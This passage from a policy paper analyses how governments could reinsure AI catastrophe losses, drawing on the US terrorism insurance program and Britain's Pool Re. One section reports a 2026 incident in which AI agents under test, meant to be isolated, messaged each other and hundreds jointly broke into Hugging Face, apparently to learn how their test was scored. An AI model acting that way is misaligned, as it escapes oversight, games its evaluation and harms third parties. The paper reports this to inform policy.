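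Protecting a developer from losses can remove its financial reason to buy a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe from 5 percent to 2 percent. A developer that would have to pay the whole loss saves an average of $30 million a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. A developer that can lose no more than $300 million saves an average of only $9 million a year, less than the safeguard costs.

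The small developer in the hospital example already has this problem, since it can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Free public reinsurance above $300 million would leave its incentives about the same. It would weaken the incentives of a rich developer more, because that developer would otherwise have to pay the whole $1 billion. A backstop for developers' liability is therefore most dangerous when it covers companies that could pay for the losses themselves.

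The strongest argument for covering developers' liability is that insurers might make developers more careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says insurers can inspect the company, set premiums according to risk, refuse cover, and leave the policyholder with part of the loss. He argues that this works particularly well for catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, because customers don't punish the company enough for that kind of harm. A hospital's insurer can require the hospital to keep backups, but it can't inspect an AI laboratory. In the example, an insurer covering the full $1 billion could cut the developer's premium by about $30 million if the developer bought the safeguard.

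But that discount disappears if the government covers all losses above $300 million for free, because the insurer then saves only $9 million. The reply supports requiring developers to carry liability insurance, but it supports public reinsurance only if the government prices the risk nearly as well as a private insurer would. Trout also concedes, against his employer's interest, that insurance often increases carelessness, that insurers' efforts don't always make up for it, and that getting the benefit for AI would require a carefully designed mandate.

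In an earlier paper, Trout favors making developers liable without proof of fault, up to a cap. He thinks a cap much above $200 billion would not make developers more cautious and would only reduce AI development. Nobody has measured how developers respond to losses of that size. Some critics of frontier AI would count less development as a benefit.

Because of the difference in control, the terrorism analogy fails for developers' liability, and a government has good reason not to reinsure that liability on the terms it offers for terrorism. The difference weakens the case for reinsuring victims' policies much less. A hospital chain facing an AI-assisted attack is in roughly the same position as an office owner facing a bomb, because it can limit the damage but didn't create the threat. The comparison is weaker for a business that gave a badly tested AI agent control of its own systems, and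 its insurer should charge it more.

### Recovering the money from the developer

Cover for victims can still subsidize developers indirectly. Hospitals whose insurance has paid most of their losses have less reason to sue the developer, and if the government doesn't sue to recover what it paid, the developer escapes part of the cost. A government that reinsures victims should therefore take over their claims, up to the amount it has paid.

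The Act behind the terrorism program already gives the United States this right of subrogation for whatever it pays, and the regulations forbid an insurer to waive its own right to sue over losses it includes in its federal claim. Nobody had tested either rule by 2022, when Webel reported that the program had never made a payment. The right may not be worth much after a terrorist attack, since the people responsible are often dead, hidden or protected by a foreign state. Families of September 11 victims hold court judgments against state sponsors of terrorism and seek payment from a separate federal fund for such judgments. Akin Gump's *Compensation for 9/11 Victims and Their Families*, which argues for the families, projects that surviving spouses and dependents will get less than 15 percent of their eligible claims before that fund closes.

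AI developers are much easier to collect from than terrorists, and this is the one respect in which AI suits a public backstop better than terrorism does. The largest developers are easy to find, and Anthropic alone could repay billions. But ordinary subrogation gives the state only the claim that the victim had. A hospital that used the developer's product may have signed a contract limiting what it can recover. The state would be bound by that limit and would face the same difficulty in proving fault. A new law could give the state its own claim, free of such contracts and requiring proof only that the developer's system caused the loss. Legislators would still have to decide how to divide a loss when the victim's carelessness contributed to it.

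Developers would want insurance against the state's claim. They should be free to buy it, because private insurers would then have a reason to check their safety. The government should not reinsure those policies cheaply, because that would hand back the money it had just recovered.

Even with a perfect right of recovery, the state would recover a smaller share of larger losses. A rich developer could repay $10 billion, but a $100 billion claim might bankrupt it, and Anthropic's $131 billion of cash would cover about 13 percent of a $1 trillion loss. If the attacker used a model from a small company, or one that anyone can download and run, the state might recover almost nothing. For the largest losses, the right matters mainly because it gives developers a financial reason to prevent them.

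### Deaths, illness and the September 11th fund

Reinsuring the hospitals and suing the developer would still leave the patients' families waiting for compensation. Congress faced the same gap in 2001 and created a separate, publicly funded compensation fund for people injured on September 11 and the families of those killed. Families who accepted its money gave up their right to sue the airlines. By June 2004, according to Insurance Journal, the fund had paid or approved 2,425 death claims, averaging just over $2 million each and totaling about $5 billion. It had rejected 1,651 of the 4,429 injury claims.

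That turned out to be the smaller part of the cost, because Congress reopened the fund in 2011 for people who became ill later. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund reports in its *VCF 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had awarded more than $16.8 billion to over 71,000 people by the end of 2025, and that many more people have now died of illnesses linked to the attacks than died on the day. It also reports that new claims rose from about 700 a month in 2024 to 900 a month in 2025.

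An insurance backstop would handle such claims badly. The Treasury can set a final date after which insurers can report almost no new losses from a given year's attacks. This lets the government close its accounts, but a person who falls ill twenty years later can no longer claim through the program. An engineered pathogen or a chemical release from a sabotaged plant could also cause illnesses that keep appearing for many years.

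A victim-side AI backstop therefore needs a companion fund for deaths and injuries, with rules a legislature writes before the event. The rules should cover uninsured people and illnesses that appear later, and deduct what victims receive elsewhere. The terrorism program already reduces its payments when another federal program has compensated the same loss. If victims give up their right to sue in exchange for payment, the government should acquire their claims, because otherwise the fund would release the developer from liability for deaths its system helped to cause. Small businesses like the clinics would still go unpaid unless the fund also covered their losses, which none of the American precedents discussed here does.

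## Define the event that opens the scheme

Once a government has chosen whose policies it will reinsure, it has to define which events it will pay for. Insurers may learn after a catastrophe that they have no backstop if the definition is too narrow, and taxpayers end up reinsuring ordinary business failures if it is too broad. The terrorism programs pair a written definition with certification, an official decision that a particular event meets it. The American definition depends on what the attacker wanted, and the British one on whom the attacker was working with. Both assume there was an attacker, which may not be true of an AI catastrophe.

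### Certification in the United States

American insurers can claim federal money only after the Secretary of the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism, in consultation with the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Federal Insurance Office, which helps run the program, describes the conditions that the event has to meet:

1. The act was violent, or it endangered human life, property or infrastructure.
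2. It caused damage in the United States. Attacks on some aircraft and ships, and on American missions abroad, also qualify.
3. One or more individuals committed it as part of an effort to coerce American civilians, or to influence the US government by coercion.
4. It caused more than $5 million of property and casualty insurance losses. The Treasury clarified in 2021 that this condition concerns the size of the event, so exclusions and deductibles in the policies don't lower the count.
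5. It wasn't part of a war declared by Congress. This condition doesn't apply to workers' compensation.

The war exclusion removes very little, since Congress last declared war in 1942. The third condition limited the program to foreign terrorism until 2007, when Congress extended coverage to all terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026).

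Under the Act, the Secretary's decision to certify or refuse to certify is final, and no court can review it. This avoids years of litigation, but it lets the department that would have to pay the claims decide whether it owes anything.

The Treasury pays only if certified attacks cause more than $200 million of insured losses in a calendar year, a threshold known as the program trigger. If the only certified attack in a year caused $50 million of insured losses, the Treasury would pay nothing. Five such attacks in one year would pass the trigger with $250 million of losses, but each insurer would still have to bear its own deductible first. Some press reports on the 2026 bills confuse the $5 million minimum for certification with the $200 million trigger.

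### Why no Secretary has certified an attack

No Secretary has certified an attack since the program began in 2002. The best-known candidate was the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, in which two brothers killed three people and injured hundreds. President Obama called it an act of terror, but the property and casualty losses appear to have stayed below $5 million. Much of the insured cost was for medical treatment, and the program does not cover health insurance.

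The decision mattered to businesses near the finish line even though the federal government would have owed nothing. Some commercial policies pay only for certified attacks, while others exclude those and pay for the rest. A shop owner whose street the police had closed might therefore have had to wait for the Secretary's decision to learn whether the insurer would pay, and in 2013 the law set no deadline for it.

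The House has tried to fix this. The House Financial Services Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7128* (2026), a January version of the bill to renew the program, would require the Secretary to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and would bar the Secretary from certifying the attack more than 90 days after the announcement. It would also raise the minimum loss from $5 million to $10 million for attacks from 2029 onward. The House passed H.R. 7128 in June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service lists the higher minimum and the notice requirements among its provisions. The Senate's bill, passed on September 28, extends the program without these changes. Lawmakers must now compromise or adopt one of the two versions, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026).

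The higher minimum would make little difference to federal spending. An $8 million attack brings no federal money under either rule, unless other attacks push the year's total past $200 million. The 90-day limit could matter much more. The clock starts only when the Secretary announces a review, so the Secretary can avoid a decision by never opening one. And if investigators need more than 90 days to identify the attacker, insurers permanently lose the backstop for that attack. The American and British governments didn't publicly blame the Russian military for the June 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which spread malicious software through companies around the world, until the following February.

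A backstop for AI should count the deadline for a decision from the day an insurer asks for one, and should let the official reopen a refusal if new evidence appears.

### Certification in Britain

The British definition has no minimum loss. Pool Re's *Aggregate Excess of Loss Treaty Reinsurance Agreement*, a draft of its contract with member insurers for the year from April 2025, defines terrorism as acts of people working for, or in connection with, an organisation that uses force or violence to overthrow or influence any government, British or foreign.

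Pool Re must notify the Treasury of any event that it or a member insurer believes qualifies. The Treasury then has 21 days to issue a certificate. If it refuses, a tribunal can decide the question instead, an appeal that American insurers lack. Once the Treasury has certified an event, Pool Re has another 28 days to classify it as conventional or non-conventional, which affects how much of the loss the insurer bears. The non-conventional class covers nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber attacks. An insurer that disagrees with the classification can take it to a senior barrister for a binding ruling. Without a dispute, insurers should have both decisions within about seven weeks.

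Pool Re's *Annual Report* (2026) counts 13 certified events since 1993, for which Pool Re paid £634 million. They include the IRA bombings of Bishopsgate in 1993 and of Manchester and London's Docklands in 1996. Pool Re's *Annual Report* (2025) puts the payments at £1.68 billion in March 2025 prices. City AM's *Pool Re* gives 17 events and more than £1.25 billion, but the company's own reports are the better source for the number of certified events. Britain has certified more attacks than the United States partly because of the IRA's campaign and partly because its Treasury can certify attacks too small for the American program.

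The definition's link to an organisation can be hard to apply. After three men attacked people on and around London Bridge in June 2017, the Treasury took some time to issue its certificate. vLex's *Terrorism Cover For Property Damage And BI Claims* suggests that the delay arose because the attackers' ties to known terrorist groups were unclear. This is a commentator's guess, but the wording does leave doubt about people who act alone. In 2004 the Treasury published principles for interpreting the definition, and it returned to the subject in a letter to Pool Re (HM Treasury, 2025).

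Certification also can't help when the scheme doesn't cover the kind of loss that occurred. The London Bridge attackers reached Borough Market, and businesses there lost trade even where their premises were undamaged. At the time, Pool Re could cover interruption only if it followed physical damage. BIBA, the trade association of British insurance brokers, worked with Pool Re, the Treasury and members of Parliament on a 2019 law that removed this restriction, according to its *Terrorism Insurance Guide* (2022). Pool Re's members can now reinsure losses when the police close premises after an attack, and up to three months of lost trade when an attack within a mile keeps customers away. Bomb hoaxes remain outside the scheme, according to Pool Re's guide for members, because no act of terrorism has taken place.

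### How the programs added cyberattacks

Since April 2018, Pool Re has covered physical damage that terrorists cause by "remote digital interference". If they hack a factory's controls and start a fire, the scheme can pay for the building and the lost production. It pays nothing if they wipe the factory's servers without causing physical damage.

The Pool Re treaty reaches this result by excluding losses from hacking, viruses, phishing and denial-of-service attacks, and then restoring cover under these conditions:

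- The hack leads to a fire, an explosion, a flood, a collision, or damage to buildings or machinery other than computers.
- The loss is the cost of repairs, income lost because of the damage or because nearby damage blocks access, or the cost of a cancelled event.
- The attackers were not controlled by a government, acting for one or part of one.

Data, money and cryptocurrency don't count as property. The insurer has to prove the first two conditions, but the clause doesn't require proof that no government was involved. The newer cover for closures without physical damage doesn't include cyberattacks, so neither part of the scheme covers a hack that only stops a business from trading.

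The treaty's definition of a virus already includes code that an AI system generates or operates, and its definition of phishing includes deception by an AI system, but the treaty doesn't define "AI system". This wording prevents an argument that a hack doesn't count because software wrote the code. The definition of cyber terrorism includes people acting alone, but the event must also meet the general definition of terrorism, which still requires people connected with a violent organisation.

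Pool Re's private reinsurance depends on the same certificate. Artemis' *Pool Re completes renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement* reports that it covers attacks certified by the government, including damage from remote digital interference. An AI scheme should copy this arrangement. Otherwise a private reinsurer could refuse a claim by arguing that an event the government had certified wasn't an AI catastrophe.

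The United States added cyber cover with much less drafting. The Act barely mentions cyberterrorism, and the Treasury confirmed in guidance in December 2016 that the program includes stand-alone cyber liability policies. The Treasury has no equivalent of Pool Re's list of fires and floods, and it doesn't automatically exclude hackers who work for a foreign state. But the Secretary still has to find damage in the United States, a loss above the minimum and an intent to coerce.

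Intent is likely to be the obstacle to certification. The Federal Insurance Office modeled the effect of three cyber catastrophes on insurers in the program. Two were ransomware attacks, one on an email provider and the other on an operating system. Ransomware attackers usually want money. Unless they also wanted to coerce the public or the government, the Secretary could not certify the event, however large the losses. In 2022 the GAO recommended that two federal agencies jointly assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks on infrastructure need a federal insurance response of their own.

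### Finding out who did it

A hacker can be harder to identify than a bomber, who usually leaves a body, a vehicle or a claim of responsibility. Hackers can route an attack through computers in several countries, use stolen tools and leave false clues. Intelligence agencies may know who was responsible but refuse to publish the evidence because it would reveal their sources.

If a foreign intelligence service hired criminals to cause an explosion at a British chemical plant, the insurers would lose their reinsurance once the connection became known. The American program could pay in the same case if the Secretary was satisfied that the attack was meant to coerce. If nobody could identify the attackers, the Secretary would have to infer their motive from the target or any demands.

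AI makes the problem worse because it allows one person to carry out an attack that once required a skilled team, so investigators can infer less from the attack's sophistication. Investigators also have to determine whether the attacker used AI and, if so, which model. Neither terrorism program requires that finding before it pays.

### Two AI cases under the American test

Suppose a person uses an AI system to find flaws in the control software of an American power grid, then destroys several large transformers and leaves two states without electricity for a week. Using AI makes no difference to the American test, because an individual still committed the attack. The Secretary could certify the attack if the attacker demanded a change in government policy, but probably not if the attacker only wanted a ransom from the power company, even though the damage would be the same.

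In the second case, no human intended an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the test was scored.

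| Condition | A person damages the grid with AI | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or dangerous act | Met | Arguable, as a danger to property |
| Damage in the United States | Met | Uncertain if nothing physical broke |
| Individuals committed it | Met | Not met |
| Intent to coerce civilians or the government | Depends on the motive | Not met |
| More than $5 million of insured losses | Almost certainly met | Unknown |
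| Outside a declared war | Met | Met |
| Could the Secretary certify it? | Yes, if the aim was to coerce | No |

The Hugging Face intrusion would not meet the definition of terrorism even if the agents had spread into hospitals and payment systems and cost insurers $100 billion, because no individual would have committed the act to coerce anyone. OpenAI's employees ran the test, but they didn't intend the attack. Even an AI system that tried to coerce a government on its own initiative would probably fall outside the definition, since American law normally uses "individual" to mean a human being. A Secretary might stretch the definition in an emergency, and no court could review the decision, but an insurer can't rely on that when it sets prices and buys reinsurance.

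The British test gives a worse result for the grid. An attack by a person acting alone might not qualify because no organisation was involved, and one by a state's agents would not qualify because of the exclusion for governments. Even if the attacker belonged to a terrorist group, the scheme would pay for the burned transformers and for some businesses within a mile of them, but not for the thousands of businesses elsewhere that lost power. The Hugging Face intrusion would not qualify either, because no people were acting for a violent organisation.

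Extending the terrorism programs to AI would therefore cover some malicious uses but not accidents, faulty models or loss of control. To cover those, a government has to write a new definition that doesn't depend on motive.

### Three possible triggers for AI

**Official certification.** An official could certify that the misuse, failure or uncontrolled action of an AI system contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Insurers already know how to work with certificates, and an official can handle events that nobody foresaw when the law was written. But the official has reasons to decide wrongly. A finance ministry saves money by refusing, while a government before an election may want to certify any disaster with angry victims. Ministers may also hesitate to blame a company they regard as a national asset. The British deadline and tribunal would reduce these problems, and giving the decision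 to a panel outside the ministry that pays would reduce them further.

**A loss threshold.** The scheme could open automatically when insured losses from one event pass a set figure, say $10 billion within 30 days. Nobody would have to establish a motive or name an attacker. But a threshold with no test of cause would also open the scheme for hurricanes, so the law still has to describe the kind of event covered and define what counts as one event. If a faulty model makes bad decisions at 50,000 companies over eight months, insurers will want to add the losses together, and the Treasury will want to treat them as 50,000 separate failures. The total may also be hard to calculate, because most AI exposure is in ordinary policies that don't mention AI, and insurers may record the claims as fire, fraud or professional error. A sharp threshold also encourages high early estimates, since the scheme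 would pay nothing on losses of $9.9 billion but would pay on $10.1 billion. Paying only for losses above the threshold weakens that incentive.

The scheme could require a technical finding that a particular model caused the harm. This trigger fits the purpose of an AI backstop most closely, but it is the slowest and the easiest to defeat. The best evidence is usually in the developer's records, and the developer may expect lawsuits if it hands them over. In the Hugging Face case, the records existed and the developer investigated. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13, and the company concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. METR's findings followed on August 26. Investigators would probably have much less evidence if the attacker had downloaded a model and run it on a private computer, where no developer keeps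 a record. They would also have to decide whether the attack would have succeeded without AI, and experts could disagree about that for years.

These triggers work better in combination than alone. Insurers need to know quickly whether they have reinsurance, but a developer is entitled to a careful finding before the state makes it pay. The backstop could therefore open when losses pass the threshold and a panel certifies, within a few weeks, that there are reasonable grounds to believe an AI system contributed. The technical investigation would continue after payments began, and its result would decide only whether the state could recover its money from a developer. Taxpayers would sometimes bear the cost of an event that turned out to have little to do with AI, but making every hospital and factory wait for the investigation would defeat the purpose of insuring them.

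Some losses would be better covered without asking whether AI was involved. A business that loses its computer systems for a month suffers the same loss whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code, so a backstop for very large cyber losses from any cause would avoid disputes over AI's role. Investigators may also never learn whether the person who engineered a pandemic pathogen had help from a model, so a pandemic scheme could pay on a measured event, such as an official closure order. The backstop would then need an AI-specific trigger mainly for physical accidents and for failures of AI systems that involve no attack.

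## Split the loss between insurers and the state

Once an event qualifies for a backstop, the American terrorism program uses four numbers to divide the loss between insurers and the government. An AI law could easily copy these numbers, but they work for terrorism mainly because insurers sell so much other commercial insurance. A scheme that counted only AI insurance would leave the state with most of a large loss and could still bankrupt the insurers.

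### The American formula

The law, in the text that the U.S. Department of the Treasury publishes, applies the numbers in this order:

1. The year's insured losses must pass the $200 million program trigger.
2. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the year before, in all the lines that the program covers (its deductible). Affiliated companies count as one insurer.
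3. Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses. The insurer pays the other 20 percent (the co-share), which gives it a reason to resist inflated claims.
4. If insured losses for the year pass $100 billion, the Treasury pays nothing toward the excess, and neither does any insurer that has met its deductible (the cap).

Insurers pay the government no premium for this cover. Instead, the Treasury collects money after an attack through surcharges on later policies (Webel, 2025, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*). Insurers do charge their customers for terrorism cover, and the Federal Insurance Office estimates that they earned about $77 billion from it between 2003 and 2025.

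If every affected insurer loses more than its deductible, the Treasury's initial payment is:

Treasury's payment = 80% × (insured losses − affected insurers' deductibles)

Two invented attacks show how this works.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Insured losses | $30 billion | $100 billion |
| Affected insurers' deductibles | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Losses above the deductibles | $20 billion | $70 billion |
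| Insurers' 20 percent co-share | $4 billion | $14 billion |
| **Insurers pay** | **$14 billion** | **$44 billion** |
| **Treasury pays** | **$16 billion** | **$56 billion** |

Event B is close to what the industry expects. The Reinsurance Association of America puts the federal share of a $100 billion loss at 51 percent, according to testimony from the broker Marsh (Sartain, 2025, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*). Under the formula, that share implies deductibles of about $36 billion.

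### Why concentrated losses cost the Treasury more

Webel puts the combined deductibles of all insurers in the program at about $63 billion. No real attack would use the full amount, because an insurer with no customers near the attack would pay nothing, and an insurer that lost less than its deductible would pay only what it lost.

If the $30 billion loss in Event A fell on more insurers, with combined deductibles of $20 billion instead of $10 billion, they would pay $22 billion and the Treasury $8 billion. If a single insurer with a $2 billion deductible bore the whole loss, it would pay $7.6 billion and the Treasury $22.4 billion. The Treasury pays 80 cents more for each dollar by which the combined deductible falls.

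The effect also appears when insurers apply the formula to the policies they have sold. The Federal Insurance Office asks them each year to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. The 2025 scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, would have cost the surveyed insurers about $1.5 billion. The Treasury would have paid 68 percent of the losses of captives, which are insurers that companies set up to insure themselves. It would have paid nothing to the larger American insurers, although their losses would have been greater. Captives have small deductibles because they collect small premiums.

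The 2026 attack is closer to an AI catastrophe. It struck data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, and disrupted their cloud services. Insurers estimated their losses at $14.6 billion, mostly under cyber policies, and the Treasury's share at $4.8 billion. The Treasury would have covered 48 percent of captives' losses and about 26 percent of other insurers' losses. The survey left out small insurers and all liability claims, so total losses could be higher.

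The captives' trade association argues that its members recover more because they insure riskier places. The Federal Insurance Office agrees that captives insure more property in big cities, but says their low deductibles usually explain the higher payments.

This could become a serious loophole in an AI scheme. Suppose a developer's captive collects $50 million a year in premiums and insures the developer for $5 billion. After a total loss, the captive would pay a $10 million deductible and a $998 million co-share. Taxpayers would pay the other $3.99 billion, even if the developer could easily have covered the whole loss. This scenario is plausible because OpenAI has already considered insuring itself.

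### The gap below the trigger

Webel finds that the roughly 60 largest insurers have deductibles above $200 million, so the trigger hardly matters for them. A smaller insurer can lose far more than its deductible and still receive nothing if total insured losses stay below the trigger.

An insurer with $100 million of premiums has a $20 million deductible. If an attack causes $180 million of insured losses and the insurer bears $150 million of them, it pays the full $150 million because the total is too low to open the program. If other insurers' losses bring the total to $210 million, the program opens and the insurer pays only $46 million. The Federal Insurance Office reports that a significant number of small insurers could suffer a loss that exceeds their deductible without the program opening, and have no private reinsurance for it.

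An AI backstop with a higher trigger would leave insurers to cover more losses themselves. If it paid only when losses passed $10 billion, a $3 billion failure could bankrupt several insurers that specialized in AI without triggering it. Private reinsurance could cover losses below the trigger if insurers could buy enough of it. Otherwise, the law could add a second trigger that opened the backstop to any insurer whose AI losses exceeded a set share of its capital.

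### What happens above the cap

Suppose Event B caused $150 billion of insured losses instead of $100 billion and affected the same insurers. Insurers would still pay $44 billion and the Treasury $56 billion. Policyholders would bear the other $50 billion and receive an average of 67 cents per dollar of insured loss.

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program; Cap on Annual Liability* (2009) sets out how insurers would ration money under the cap. The Treasury announces a percentage, and insurers pay that share of every claim they haven't yet settled. The Treasury sets the percentage cautiously low at first and raises it if the money lasts. It can pause payments for up to two weeks while it calculates the percentage, though insurers may keep paying at their own risk. Claims that insurers have already settled aren't reduced, so a business with a simple claim and a good lawyer may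 recover more than one whose losses take months to measure.

Under the law until 2007, Congress would decide how to pay for losses above the cap and where the money would come from. That year's reauthorization deleted this clause and required only that the Treasury notify Congress. Webel adds that Congress has never adjusted the cap for inflation, which would have raised it to nearly $180 billion by 2025.

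Workers' compensation is the hardest case because its benefits are unlimited. Sartain cites a model in which an anthrax attack on New York costs workers' compensation insurers alone $209 billion. Under the cap, they and the Treasury would pay less than half of that. When the Treasury drafted its rule, one commenter warned that state officials might order insurers to continue full benefits during a pause. The Treasury agreed to consult the states first and gave itself the option of setting a low interim percentage instead of a pause.

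An engineered pathogen could cause losses that large or much larger. If a trillion dollars of insured losses met the same $100 billion cap, policyholders would receive 10 percent of their insured losses. The cap would keep the state's legal liability predictable, but few governments could refuse further help after such a disaster. An AI law should therefore keep a cap and specify who is paid first if the money runs short. Medical care and lost wages have a stronger claim than business income, but the American rule applies the same percentage to all of them.

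### Which number protects taxpayers

In the GAO's modeling, the industry aggregate retention had more effect on the cost to taxpayers than raising the deductible or the co-share. The retention is the yearly figure below which the Treasury must use surcharges to recover what it paid.

Naamane (2025), in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, gives estimates of what a $50 billion attack in 2012 would have cost the federal government, after mandatory recoupment, if the losses had fallen equally on the ten largest insurers.

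| Rules | Federal cost |
|---|---|
| The rules in force in 2014 | $23 billion |
| Aggregate retention raised from $27.5 billion to $35 billion | $15 billion |
| Deductible raised from 20 percent to more than 35 percent of premiums | About $15 billion |
| Higher co-share | No observable change from $23 billion |

The first two results are roughly the loss minus the retention. A $50 billion loss leaves $22.5 billion after a $27.5 billion retention, or $15 billion after a $35 billion retention. A higher co-share makes insurers pay more upfront but reduces the surcharges by a similar amount, so the net cost to taxpayers stays about the same. A higher deductible has the same effect until insurers' own payments exceed the retention.

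Naamane presented these figures in 2025, but they come from modeling the GAO published in 2014, and the $23 billion is out of date. The Federal Insurance Office gives the retention as $58.7 billion for 2026, so the Treasury would now have to recover everything it paid after a $50 billion attack.

The modeling is still useful for an AI scheme because it separates insurers' survival from taxpayers' eventual losses. The deductible and co-share largely determine how much insurers must pay soon after a catastrophe, and so whether they survive it. The retention has more influence on how much taxpayers ultimately lose. A government that raised the co-share to save public money might save very little and make insurers more likely to fail.

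Most of the insurers the GAO surveyed for the 2014 report said that a higher deductible or co-share could lead them to reduce cover or charge more. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the deductible is a heavy burden for the smallest companies. By Sartain's figures, it averages 19 percent of surplus for insurers with less than $25 million of surplus, and 9 percent for those with more than $5 billion.

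### Why the formula fails for AI

The American deductible is large because it is calculated from premiums for fires, injuries, lawsuits and everything else in the covered lines. The Federal Insurance Office puts those premiums at $327 billion for 2025, including captives and foreign insurers. Twenty percent of that is about $65 billion. Terrorism premiums have been only 1 to 2 percent of the total, so deductibles based on them alone would come to about $1 billion for the whole industry.

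An AI backstop that used only AI premiums would have this problem from the start. Suppose insurers collect $1 billion a year for AI cover, and one catastrophe causes $100 billion of insured losses:

- The deductible is 20 percent of $1 billion, or $0.2 billion.
- The co-share is 20 percent of the remaining $99.8 billion, or about $20 billion.
- Insurers therefore pay $20.2 billion and the state pays $79.8 billion.

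The state would pay 80 percent of the loss, and insurers would owe the other 20 percent, equal to about twenty years of AI premiums. Insurers that specialized in AI would fail, leaving part of that share unpaid. The industry as a whole could afford it, since Webel puts the surplus of American property and casualty insurers at $1.08 trillion. But only the companies that had sold AI cover would owe the money, and a large insurer that anticipated such a loss might decide not to sell it.

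Insurers could face $100 billion of claims on $1 billion of AI premiums, because cyber insurance already has a higher ratio of cover to premiums than that. In the Federal Insurance Office's data for 2024, insurers collected $4.79 billion in cyber premiums and promised up to $1.94 trillion of cover. At that ratio, $1 billion of AI premiums would come with about $405 billion of cover.

Basing the deductible on AI premiums has two further faults. It rewards underpricing, because an insurer that halves its price for the same cover also halves its deductible. It also uses last year's premiums, so if an insurer's AI business triples in a year, its deductible will be less than 7 percent of its current premiums. The American law lets the Treasury adjust the deductible for a new insurer without a full year of business, but not for an established insurer that is growing fast.

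The government could instead base the deductible on all of an insurer's commercial premiums, as the American scheme does. This suits AI losses that fall under ordinary policies, as most now would, but it works badly for dedicated AI policies because it would do least to attract the insurers with the most capital. An insurer with $10 billion of commercial premiums would have a $2 billion deductible, so if it sold $500 million of AI cover, the backstop would never pay it anything. A specialist with hardly any other business would get public money almost from the first claim.

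The deductible would be better based on the insurer's surplus, the money that has to absorb the loss. The law could set the deductible at 10 percent of surplus, similar to what many insurers face under the terrorism program, and cap the deductible and co-share together at 15 percent. The table applies these illustrative percentages to an insurer with $1 billion of surplus and $20 million of AI premiums, and keeps the 20 percent co-share.

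| AI claims against the insurer | Deductible based on AI premiums | Deductible based on surplus, with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Insurer $23 million, state $77 million | Insurer $100 million, state nothing |
| $1 billion | Insurer $203 million, state $797 million | Insurer $150 million, state $850 million |
| $6 billion | Insurer $1.2 billion, state $4.8 billion | Insurer $150 million, state $5.85 billion |

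With the premium base, the state pays most of a small loss that the insurer could have handled alone, and a $6 billion loss still bankrupts the insurer. The surplus base leaves the small loss to the insurer and keeps it solvent after the large one. The state pays more for the largest losses this way, but the premium base wouldn't have saved the state much, because an insolvent insurer can't pay its co-share.

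A developer's captive insurer needs a stricter rule, because the developer can choose to give it very little capital. Its deductible should be based on the developer's resources. A deductible of 10 percent of Anthropic's $131 billion in cash, for example, would be about $13 billion.

The limit also weakens an insurer's incentive to control losses. In the example, the insurer reaches the limit at $350 million of claims and has no financial reason to resist inflated claims after that. It could also sell as much AI cover as it liked, knowing that one bad year could cost it no more than $150 million. The government would have to check large claims itself and restrict how much AI cover an insurer could sell for each dollar of surplus.

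## Recover public money after the event

The $16 billion that the Treasury would pay after Event A is in effect a loan. Commercial insurance customers across the country would repay it, with a large markup, through surcharges on their policies. They would repay less after Event B, even though the Treasury would have spent $56 billion. The recoupment formula causes this odd result, so an AI law should not copy it without changes.

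### The recoupment formula

Congress' *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (2002), as later amended, sets the compulsory part of the recovery in two steps:

Mandatory base = aggregate retention − losses that insurers bear themselves

Surcharges = 140% × mandatory base

The aggregate retention is the year's total insured losses or a figure the Treasury calculates every year ($58.7 billion for 2026), whichever is lower.

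| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Insured losses | $30 billion | $100 billion |
| Insurers bear | $14 billion | $44 billion |
| Treasury pays | $16 billion | $56 billion |
| Aggregate retention | $30 billion | $58.7 billion |
| Mandatory base | $16 billion | $14.7 billion |
| **Surcharges at 140 percent** | **$22.4 billion** | **$20.5 billion** |
| Federal spending outside the base | Nothing | $41.3 billion |

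If losses are $58.7 billion or less, the Treasury must recover everything it paid. Above that point, the retention stops growing but insurers' own payments keep rising, and each extra dollar they pay reduces the base for the surcharges by a dollar. If deductibles came to 30 percent of losses, as in Event B, the surcharges would peak at $46 billion for an attack that cost $58.7 billion and would be lower for larger attacks.

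The retention is the amount Congress expects insurers and their customers to bear together, so customers owe less when insurers have paid more of it. But under this rule, taxpayers bear much of the cost of the worst attacks and make money on smaller ones. The Treasury would collect $6.4 billion more than it spent on Event A, before interest, and $35.5 billion less than it spent on Event B.

The Secretary may recover the other $41.3 billion but doesn't have to. In deciding, the Secretary must weigh the cost to taxpayers, the state of the insurance market, and whether small and medium-sized businesses can afford their insurance. A discretionary surcharge can't exceed 3 percent of a policy's premium in any year. A 3 percent surcharge on the program's $327 billion of premiums would raise about $9.8 billion a year, so recovering the full $41.3 billion would take more than four years.

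### Why the retention keeps rising

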